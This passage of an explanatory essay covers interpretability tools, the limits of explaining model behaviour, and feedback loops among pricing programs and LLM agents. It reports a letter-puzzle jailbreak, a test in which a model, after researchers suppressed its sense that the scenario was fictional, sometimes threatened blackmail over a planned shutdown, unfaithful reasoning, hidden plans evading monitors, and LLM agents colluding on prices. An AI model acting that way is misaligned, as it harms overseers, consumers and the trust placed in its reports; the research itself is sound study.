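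The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest cases, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction at each layer for whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the attention patterns (which positions the model draws information from) from the original run. Because the corrected copy is built to give exactly the original output, the match is no evidence that it works the same way as the model.

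With the attention patterns fixed, the strength of a link is the activity of the first feature times the weight that connects it to the second. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. To find the nodes that matter most, Ameisen and colleagues convert the links into shares and multiply them along every path to the output. These invented numbers show the calculation:

| Node | Share of its input from each source |
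|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "say Austin" 60%, "Texas" 30%, error 10% |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" 50%, "say a capital" 40%, error 10% |
| "Texas" | the word "Dallas" 80%, error 20% |
| "say a capital" | the word "capital" 90%, error 10% |

"Texas" contributes 30 per cent directly and half of the 60 per cent that comes through "say Austin", for a total of 60 per cent. When the influence is traced back to the beginning, 48 per cent comes from the word "Dallas", about 22 per cent from "capital" and about 30 per cent from errors. The tracing always ends, because every link runs from an earlier layer to a later one. In a diagram with feedback loops, a path could go round a loop indefinitely.

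In one real graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61 per cent of the influence came from the words of the prompt and 39 per cent from errors. The features of an older method that treats each layer separately accounted for only 37 per cent.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning the least influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about a fifth. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers merge features with similar roles by hand, a form of chunking. The simplified diagrams in their papers are easier to hold in mind but omit much of what the method found.

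### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have identified the state first and then its capital. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital. Together, these activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin.

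To find out whether the real model used the Texas step, they changed features and ran the rest of the model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
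| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second prompt, about Oakland. Swapping them in for the Texas features gives the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because recalling a purely memorized sentence would have involved no Texas step to replace.

These tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. They also try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. In a broader test, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after a change, the corrected copy responded much as the original did, but the differences grew over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable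 for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and it does not mean they can explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviour. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

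Many of the failures involve attention. For example, Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking option B, 1945. The graph showed that the letter B came from the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct. The model did this through its attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

In other cases, the error nodes hide the important part of the computation. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

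A graph also leaves out inactive features, which are sometimes needed to explain an answer. Haiku declines by default to answer questions about unknown people. Features for familiar names suppress this default, so explaining an invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up Michael Batkin. Without that comparison, a researcher would have had to search millions of inactive features.

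These failures look like limits of the current tools, since a better method might explain attention or find the silent features automatically. The narrowness of features may be a harder problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that each covered some of the contexts. Larger substitutes copied the model more accurately but had narrower features, so a reader had to combine more of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest arranging features in a hierarchy so that a reader could choose the level of detail.

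### Reading intermediate steps as words

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights anyone can download (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A year later, its researchers published the Jacobian lens, a way to look for intermediate steps with much less compute (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). It translates a model's internal state into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

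The method starts by calculating how a small change in the state h at layer ℓ would affect the final state, both at the same token and at all later ones. The matrix J(ℓ) is the average of these effects over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ).

Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) estimates the final state it would usually lead to, and the model's output stage converts that estimate into a score for each word. Because J(ℓ) is an average, the scores reflect what the state generally disposes the model to say rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

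For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

They repeated the swap on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate fact. The swap produced the answer matching the new fact in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often the swap works, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier estimate that graphs gave insight into a quarter of prompts.

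The readable words account for only a small part of the model's state, but on the questions tested, that part affected the answers more than the rest did. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the state that a few of the lens's word patterns can reproduce together, and it never made up more than 10 per cent of the variation in the state. They split the model's pattern for an intermediate fact into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they also prevented the remainder from acting through the J-space, that figure fell to 6 per cent.

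Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and asked it to name a famous author who wrote in that language. It named Gabriel García Márquez, and after they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" had been visible through the lens in both tasks, so seeing a word there does not show that the model is using it. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict in general which tasks will use the J-space.

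The model's vocabulary gives researchers a list of things to look for with the lens, which partly solves a problem that the Sokoban researchers could avoid. But the list contains only single tokens, so "prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions that try to hijack a model, shows up as two separate words. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, and some readings make no sense to the researchers. Once J(ℓ) is available, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer instead of hours of work, but it does not show what caused a word to appear.

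Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

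### Using AI systems as analysts

AI systems can do some of the work of interpreting neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text and how active each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, was on them, and had it describe each neuron. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on other text. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score.

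Ameisen and colleagues also used a language model to label features, but generally found people's labels more reliable. For additions of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check their own labels against what each feature did on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found several mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". They expect features for something like refusal, which nobody can check so exhaustively, to be much harder to label. They suggest that automated methods may have to become better than people at labelling.

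Newer methods describe a model's internal state in whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that trains a model to answer questions about another model's internal state. Another compresses a state into text, then tries to reconstruct the state from it. Such descriptions can express relations that a list of words cannot, but they take more resources to produce and may include claims with no basis in the state. An automated analyst's explanations should therefore be checked by intervening on the model, just as a person's should. Automation could save the few hours of work per prompt without making the explanations more accurate. It is also unclear whether an explanation that only a machine can follow counts as human understanding.

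### From one token to hours of work

An attribution graph explains one token. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Researchers could skip the unimportant tokens, but they would first have to identify them.

The passes are also connected. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the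 model does not always plan or because their method did not detect the plan.

The graph for "rabbit" can reach back to the line break because the model has already processed that token. It does not explain each word in between, and those words become input for the rest of the line. This loop can also sustain a mistake. Anthropic tested a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, in which the first letters of some words spelled "bomb". Haiku put the letters together and began to give instructions. Features that favour grammatical consistency then helped to keep the sentence going, and the model refused only after finishing it.

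Chance also limits what a graph can predict. Suppose a model gives "archive" a probability of 51 per cent and "delete" 49 per cent, and the program picks between them at random. A graph could explain both probabilities perfectly without showing which word the program would pick, and an agent would do very different things depending on the word.

When a model uses tools, explaining the model may not explain the whole system. If a language model replaced the shopkeeper who ignored outstanding orders, an attribution graph could correctly explain each order it placed. But the endless cycle of shortage and surplus comes from the delivery delay, which is outside the model. Without the delay there would be no cycle, yet the graph for the first order would be the same. Someone who knew only the ordering rule and the delay could predict the cycle without looking inside the model.

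An agent that works for hours has more such loops. It may condense its notes whenever they become too long, then rely on the condensed version. If an instruction has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each round of condensing, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 rounds. An overseer could estimate the risk of losing an instruction better by testing the note-keeping over many long runs than by tracing a single pass.

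Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, which is much faster than studying graphs. But a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, as taught in school, but its graph showed one set of features estimating the total while another worked out the last digit. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

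### Predicting outputs for new prompts

A correct explanation does not necessarily help a person predict what a model will do. Researchers have tested this mostly with simpler models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants on models that estimated apartment prices. Each model used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. Those who saw the two-fact model's formula were best at predicting its estimates. But seeing a formula made people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

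*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five kinds of explanation for models that classified text or tables of data. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Few comparisons showed a clear benefit, and participants' ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them.

The more recent *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 large language models to explain their answers and tested whether the explanations helped an observer predict the models' answers to altered versions of the questions. The 7,000 altered questions covered health, business and ethics. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. If an observer was right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, closing a quarter of the gap would raise that to 85 per cent. Between 5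 and 15 per cent of the explanations were seriously misleading. The observers were other language models, so people might gain more or less.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test with attribution graphs. As with the Sokoban network, such a test should include cases where the model makes unusual mistakes, because people who know geography can predict "Austin" without the graph.

The addition example suggests that the graphs would help predict some details but not others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly implied that the tens digit would stay the same, but it was not enough to predict the last digit.

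The Jacobian lens has revealed a case where a model's good behaviour might not carry over to a new situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and came across evidence that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. This result shows that an overseer should be cautious about predicting real conduct from the test. It doesn't show how often the model would threaten blackmail in a real office, because suppressing the patterns may have disturbed other processing too.

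### The dispute over complete explanations

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of this opacity better tools can remove. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers could eventually examine a model much as doctors examine a brain with MRI. He pointed to the field's rapid progress from studying single neurons to studying features and circuits, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He worried mainly that models would become very powerful before the tools were ready.

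Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They said that years of work had produced few useful results, and that a model with a vast number of weights probably cannot be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp. They compared models to complex systems such as the weather, which scientists study without following every particle. They recommended working from the top down, first looking for patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty, then learning to control those patterns.

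In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks and using the simplest method that works. Earlier that year, the team had found that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes based on sparse autoencoders, a popular way of finding features.

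The evidence so far supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete explanations more than their doubts about studying mechanisms at all. Graphs for single tokens are too large to read without heavy simplification, and some searches for circuits are provably intractable in the worst case. But in the Dallas experiment, researchers identified an intermediate step and showed that changing it changed the answer. With the Jacobian lens, researchers have combined the two approaches by reading patterns across a whole layer, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and using those patterns to intervene in particular steps of a calculation.

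Much of the disagreement depends on what an overseer needs to know. Finding evidence of a hidden plan may require only a partial explanation, but ruling one out requires a method that would rarely miss it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a harmful plan. If a method finds such plans a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.7 per cent. If it finds them 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

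In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues also said that failing to find a problem using their graphs should only modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues declined to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch every sophisticated plan. They warned that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, and the model might then carry it out without using the J-space.

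## Pricing programs, trading programs and groups of AI agents

Even a complete explanation of one program leaves out the rules other programs follow. In April 2011, a bookseller on Amazon asked more than $23 million for a biology book because its pricing program and a competitor's kept reacting to each other. Michael Eisen, who watched this happen, describes it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

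### Two booksellers and one book

Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, listed new ones at about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

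Together the two rules form a reinforcing loop. One round multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

The number of rounds needed to get from $100 to the highest price Eisen saw is

n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 100) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52.

| Rounds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $1,078 | $11,600 | $125,000 | $1.35 million | $23.4 million |

Eisen's own figures fit this growth. Starting from bordeebook's price on the first day, ten rounds lead to the peak on 18 April.

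Neither rule looks dangerous by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut its competitor slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and needed a large margin because it planned to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1 per cent more than profnath, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the climb with a calculator. Each seller knew its own rule and could see the other's prices, but apparently nobody at either company was watching them. Eisen worked out both rules from outside the companies in a few days. The obstacle was missing information, which is a tool gap for anyone able to collect it.

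Eisen could not predict how the climb in prices would end. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Someone had evidently noticed the prices and intervened, which neither pricing rule accounted for.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no fundamental news could explain this. As with the book, the cause seems to have been inside the market, but here many firms were trading through many programs, and most of the programs' rules were secret.

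The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. It begins with a mutual fund that used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a falling market. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

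| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures fall by about 3 per cent, and share prices follow |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders rapidly buy contracts from each other and resell them |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in the futures for five seconds |
| By about 3:00 | Most prices have recovered |

The fund's program was part of a loop because its own sales could raise the volume it was following. Suppose the rest of the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m trades as buyers pass it on. If the program sells s(t) contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

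s(t+1) = 0.09·(10,000 + m·s(t)).

The gain is 0.09m. If m is 5, the gain is 0.45 and sales settle at about 1,640 contracts a minute. If m is 12, the gain is 1.08 and sales keep growing until the order runs out. This simplified model shows why the fund could not tell from its own program how fast it would sell, since that depended on how other firms' programs handled the contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, usually try not to hold many contracts for long, so they traded the same contracts repeatedly. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The high volume therefore looked like strong demand when there was very little. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how the fall spread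 to shares. Traders who profit from price differences bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which pulled share prices down by a similar amount.

Another loop came from safety measures that protected each firm but made the market as a whole less stable. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check for errors. These pauses left fewer buyers, so prices moved further, which gave other firms a reason to pause.

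People disagree about what started the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the claim that the fund's sale caused it. In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the whole order book, including orders that nobody had accepted, millisecond by millisecond. They concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen a crash as a result of them. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, which was a large, badly executed sale in a market already under strain.

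Before that afternoon, someone who knew the fund's rule could have warned that it would keep selling into a falling market, and a simulation might have shown that a crash was possible. But nobody could have predicted the crash's timing or depth without knowing the other firms' rules, holdings and upcoming orders. Reconstructing the crash took much longer than the crash itself. Regulators issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days and their main report after almost five months, and researchers were still arguing about the cause more than five years later.

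### Language models that set prices

Unlike the booksellers' programs, a language model has no fixed formula for setting prices, and its response can depend on the wording of its instructions and on everything in its notes. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested what happens when two language-model agents compete.

The researchers first tested how well different models set prices as the only seller in a market, and chose a version of GPT-4 because it did best. They then had two GPT-4 agents compete over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

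The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. With one set of instructions, their combined profits came close to what a single company controlling both firms could earn. A second set, which stated that a lower price usually brings more sales, led to significantly lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each set of instructions. They report that high prices persist with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

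To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with their own cuts over several rounds. If each agent expects this, neither has much reason to cut first. A test with one seller cannot reveal this behaviour because the seller has no competitor to respond to. Language models can also reduce competition by dividing a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where agents chose how much of several products to supply.

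The same model can also compete hard if developers connect it to the market differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had agents sell identical goods, so the cheapest seller got all the customers. Some agents saw the full history of prices and set a new price every round. Others saw only a summary of their own results and chose probabilities for different prices, which a program used to set prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Consumers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when two full-history agents competed, and 95 per cent when two summary agents did.

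Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time in a market with differentiated goods. Letting an agent choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the competitor's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

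Mixed markets were harder still to anticipate. Here the summary agents chose new probabilities every round, no seller could charge more than 0.36, and competitive prices were at or below about 0.113:

| Sellers | Average market price, last 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| One full-history and one summary agent, both seeing competitors' prices | 0.356 |
| The same pair, with the full-history agent's price hidden from the other | 0.26 |
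| Three agents of mixed types | 0.112 to 0.118 |
| Three full-history agents | 0.26 |
| Four full-history agents | 0.36 |

Hiding a price from one agent led to repeated cycles. The full-history agent raised its price, the other agent followed just below, and the full-history agent occasionally undercut it to win back customers. Adding a fourth full-history agent did not lower prices, although people usually expect more sellers to mean more competition. Each row describes single runs, so another run with four agents might have ended differently.

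### Conventions that form in a group

Groups of agents can also settle on a preference that a simple test of one agent doesn't reveal. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

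When the agents had ten names to choose from, the whole group settled on one, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Ashery and colleagues then offered only two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents tended to converge on M.

The bias came from how agents responded to experience. After one game, they chose the two names about equally often. After two, they chose M about 56 per cent of the time, averaged over the possible memories. For example, an agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent whose memory had the names reversed chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

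A group can turn such a small difference into complete agreement through a reinforcing loop. As a simplified example, suppose every agent asks three others which name they use and adopts the majority's choice. If a share p of the group uses M, the share in the next round is

3p² − 2p³.

Starting from 0.563, the share becomes 0.594, 0.639, 0.704, 0.789, 0.885, 0.963 and 0.996. In a very large group, a share that started at exactly 0.5 would stay at 0.5.

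Ashery and colleagues also tested what share of a group had to always use the other name before the group dropped its established one. The share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. Experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent, so a developer who relied on that figure could have been badly wrong in either direction.

They conclude that developers must test groups as well as individuals. This is sensible, but their results don't rule out predicting the bias from single agents. A researcher can give one agent every possible memory of two games and record its choices. That test would have revealed the preference for M before any group existed. The usual test missed it because it examined an agent with an empty memory, and agents in a group soon have memories of past games.

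### Predicting a group from its members

Several researchers have tried to predict how groups behave by measuring single agents more thoroughly. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier successes in groups where every agent can interact with every other. It extends the approach to information cascades, in which agents on a network decide whether to pass on a post. The theory linking individual responses to a post's spread is well developed, so the main task is to measure the right responses.

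Bichler and colleagues did something similar for their summary agents. They wrote a short rule that mostly keeps the previous probabilities, shifts some weight towards prices that were recently profitable, and rarely tries higher ones. They fitted the rule to some runs and used it in place of the agent in others. Its final prices differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives they tried. The rule does not explain the full-history agents, which seem to base their prices partly on how they expect competitors to react.

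Predicting each agent's next move accurately may not be enough to predict how the group behaves, a problem that *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) examines. A model that forecasts one step ahead from recorded behaviour gets new data after every step, but in a simulation of the group it must work from its own earlier forecasts. If someone estimated the booksellers' combined factor as 1.25 instead of 1.2684, the forecast price for the next round would be less than 1.5 per cent too low, but after 52 rounds the forecast would be less than half the true price. In a system dominated by balancing loops, the same error might fade.

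A forecast can also be correct for a group but wrong about its members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a language model with people in repeated games where cooperation benefits the group but costs the individual. The model reproduced how cooperation fell at first and then stabilized, but not how willingness to cooperate varied between individuals. An average cooperation rate of 50 per cent could mean that everyone cooperates half the time, or that half the group always cooperates and the other half never does. If the most cooperative members left, cooperation would change little in the first case but collapse in the second.

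In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when others need them to compete. The causes they list include information that only some agents have and destabilising dynamics like those in the Flash Crash. They also discuss emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack. Testing agents in isolation is little help in predicting what they will do once they can exchange messages.

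### What group tests can establish

Simulating a group of programs can expose problems before the programs are deployed. If either bookseller had simulated the two pricing rules together, it would have seen within seconds that the price would soar. But a company that wants to simulate a market needs its competitors' programs, or good imitations of them. Competitors have good reasons to keep their programs secret, though a regulator could demand access. Interpretability research on the company's own model would not show how its competitors' programs behave.

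The number of possible groups is another difficulty. Bichler and colleagues recommend that certification tests vary what an agent can see, how much it remembers, how often it updates and whom it competes with. With three options for each of five such features and four kinds of competitor, there are 972 combinations, which would take 9,720 simulations to run ten times each. Even if all ten runs of one combination kept prices low, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent.

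Developers can make testing easier by restricting how agents adapt. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has language models write their strategies as code before the games begin. The strategies stay fixed, so developers can read them, test them in large groups and reject dangerous ones. Reading them one at a time would not be enough, since the booksellers' rules were also short and readable but caused problems when they interacted.

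### Keeping a system within bounds

A limit can prevent some outcomes even when nobody can predict how a system will behave. If bordeebook's program had had a $200 price limit, its price would have climbed from $100 for about two rounds and then stopped rising. The seller could have set this limit without knowing profnath's rule, or even that profnath used a program. Eisen says both pricing programs lacked this kind of "sanity check".

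Trading halts apply the same idea to a whole market. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, credits its five-second pause with giving buyers time to return and starting the recovery. The timing fits, but we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause, and the company was praising its own system. The pause covered only the futures, and many shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy them were placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept.

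That summer, the SEC approved a pilot scheme that paused trading in a share if its price moved by more than 10 per cent in five minutes. By November 2010, regulators had extended it beyond the original S&P 500 companies. Such a rule slows a fall but does not limit its total size. Three falls of 10 per cent, with a halt after each, would still take 27 per cent off the price. But each halt adds a slower balancing loop, in which people can work out whether the fall reflects news or a fault and change the programs if necessary.

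The limit has to be acceptable, because the system may settle there. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, the price ceiling was also the most profitable price for the sellers as a group. One full-history agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. The two sellers split the customers, which the program counted as a sale, so both prices rose until they reached the ceiling in round 21. The ceiling stopped a spiral like the booksellers', but customers then paid the maximum for the rest of the run.

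Limits on individual agents may also fail to limit the group, as happened with the firms' automatic pauses in 2010. A thousand purchasing agents with spending caps of $500 each can together spend $500,000 on the same product within a minute. An exchange can halt everyone's trading because every order passes through it, but agents that act across many websites and companies may have no common point where anyone can see their combined activity or stop it.

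## Whether a limit of the unaided mind is permanent

Nobody could follow a thousand purchasing agents in their head, but it takes a further argument to show that such a system must always be opaque to people. The argument might go like this:

1. Working memory can hold and relate only a few quantities at once.
2. Predicting what several interacting feedback loops will do requires more quantities than that.
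3. Tools can return a prediction, but they give their users no insight into it.
4. Systems with interacting loops will therefore always be opaque to people.

The limit on working memory is well supported, but it implies little about what people can work out with aids. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014), the philosopher Michael Vlerick denies that a biological limit implies that some knowledge is permanently inaccessible.

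Whether a prediction exceeds the limit depends on how people make it. The computer room with a thermostat and fans is a counterexample to Love's view that one person must do the whole prediction. Suppose three people predict the room's temperature by talking to each other. Ann adds 20 per cent to the current excess temperature, Ben halves the excess from a minute earlier, and Carol subtracts Ben's number from Ann's. If the room has been 10 degrees too warm for two minutes, Ann says 12, Ben says 5 and Carol says 7. Together they predict two interacting loops correctly, although none of them knows both rules.

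Love's claim is more plausible for judgements that people can't divide up, such as seeing at a glance whether the temperature will settle. The three people may also not understand their prediction, since none of them could say why the excess shrinks.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that groups can understand things, not just calculate them. They hold that physicists collectively understand the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, even though probably no single scientist knows every detail behind it. They think critics who ask what one isolated brain can grasp are asking the wrong question.

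Dividing up the work helps most when the parts are independent. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, estimates that one person would need over 40 years to check the labels on the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection used to train image classifiers. Fifty people could do it in about 300 days. But if two of them accepted different labels for the same kind of object, someone would have to compare their work to notice. People dividing up a system with interacting feedback loops would have much more to compare.

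### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some problems have ordinary scientific answers that human minds can never reach. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, quote his definition, which says that a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if the ways it forms concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thought people were closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, among other things. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that people may first reach such limits with very complex systems, such as our own brains.

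Vlerick and Boudry identify three conditions for cognitive closure: the obstacle must lie in the mind, be insurmountable in principle, and put the true theory completely out of reach. People's trouble predicting systems with two feedback loops does not meet the last two conditions, because people have the concepts they need and can work out many such systems on paper. The unpredictability of events with a random cause does not meet the first, because even a perfect mind could not predict them with certainty.

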